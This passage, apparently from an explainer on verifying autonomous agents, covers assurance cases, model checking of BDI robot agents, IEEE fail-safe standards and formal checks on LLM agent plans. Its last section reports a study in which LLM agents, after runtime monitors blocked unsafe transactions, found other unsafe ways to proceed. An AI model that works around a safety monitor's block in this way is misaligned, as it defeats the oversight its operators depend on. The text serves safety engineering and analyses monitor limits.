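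A proof can enter the process through an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. For the inspection robot, the main claim might be that it does not hit anything in a particular waste store. The five statements in the table of links would sit below this claim, each with its own evidence. The AJPF result would support one of them, and its assumptions would be stated as further claims, so an assessor could ask who had checked that the signal arrives.

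In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues object that evidence from development and evidence from operation usually go into separate arguments, which cannot adapt when the system changes. Runtime monitors can connect the two. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the team can see which part of the assurance case no longer has support. If a programmer adds a plan, the team has to run AJPF again but can keep its measurements of the sensor.

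Standards in this area are recent, and some are unfinished. The engineering association IEEE sets out principles for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in its standard 7009-2024. Benjumea and colleagues reported in November 2025 that another IEEE working group, P7009.1, was addressing safety management and how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally. Both concern limiting harm when something goes wrong, which a proof about decisions does not do by itself.

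Winikoff and Cranefield reach a similar position by comparing agents with people. Training, testing and certifying a pilot or a surgeon cannot guarantee that the person will act appropriately in every situation. Society relies on pilots anyway, with safeguards such as a co-pilot and procedures for double-checking information. Winikoff and Cranefield recommend safeguards for BDI agents too, wherever a mistake could have dire consequences.

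Passing tests is weaker evidence about an agent than about a pilot. An examiner who has seen a pilot handle 20 emergencies can reasonably expect sensible behaviour in a somewhat different one, because the pilot understands what an aircraft is for. The go-home agent can pass 20 tests and then try to ride a bicycle that is not there. Every copy of the agent will also make the same mistake, whereas two pilots may not. However, a model checker can inspect every decision a small agent program might make, which no examiner can do for a pilot.

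Safeguards need the same scrutiny as the agent. The inspection robot's safety system stops the robot, but Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot stopped near a hazard is not necessarily safe. They say a full safety argument would have to define which states are safe, how the robot recovers and which faults it can tolerate.

### Agents driven by language models

An agent driven by a large language model writes its steps as it goes, so it has no hand-written plan library to check. Engineers mostly verify a single plan, a workflow or a rule that surrounds the agent. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of such methods and identified the specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In *Bridging LLM Planning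 Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans for a model checker, which then judged whether each plan was valid. This scored 96.3% on a measure that combines false approvals and false rejections, but GPT-5 scored 99.65% when it judged the plans directly, and some translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, researchers blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, the agents completed under 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a safety rule. The survey gives the evidence for seven of its nine main findings the lowest certainty rating. A BDI agent can also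 look for another route when a monitor blocks an action, but only among plans that a programmer wrote and an engineer can check in advance.
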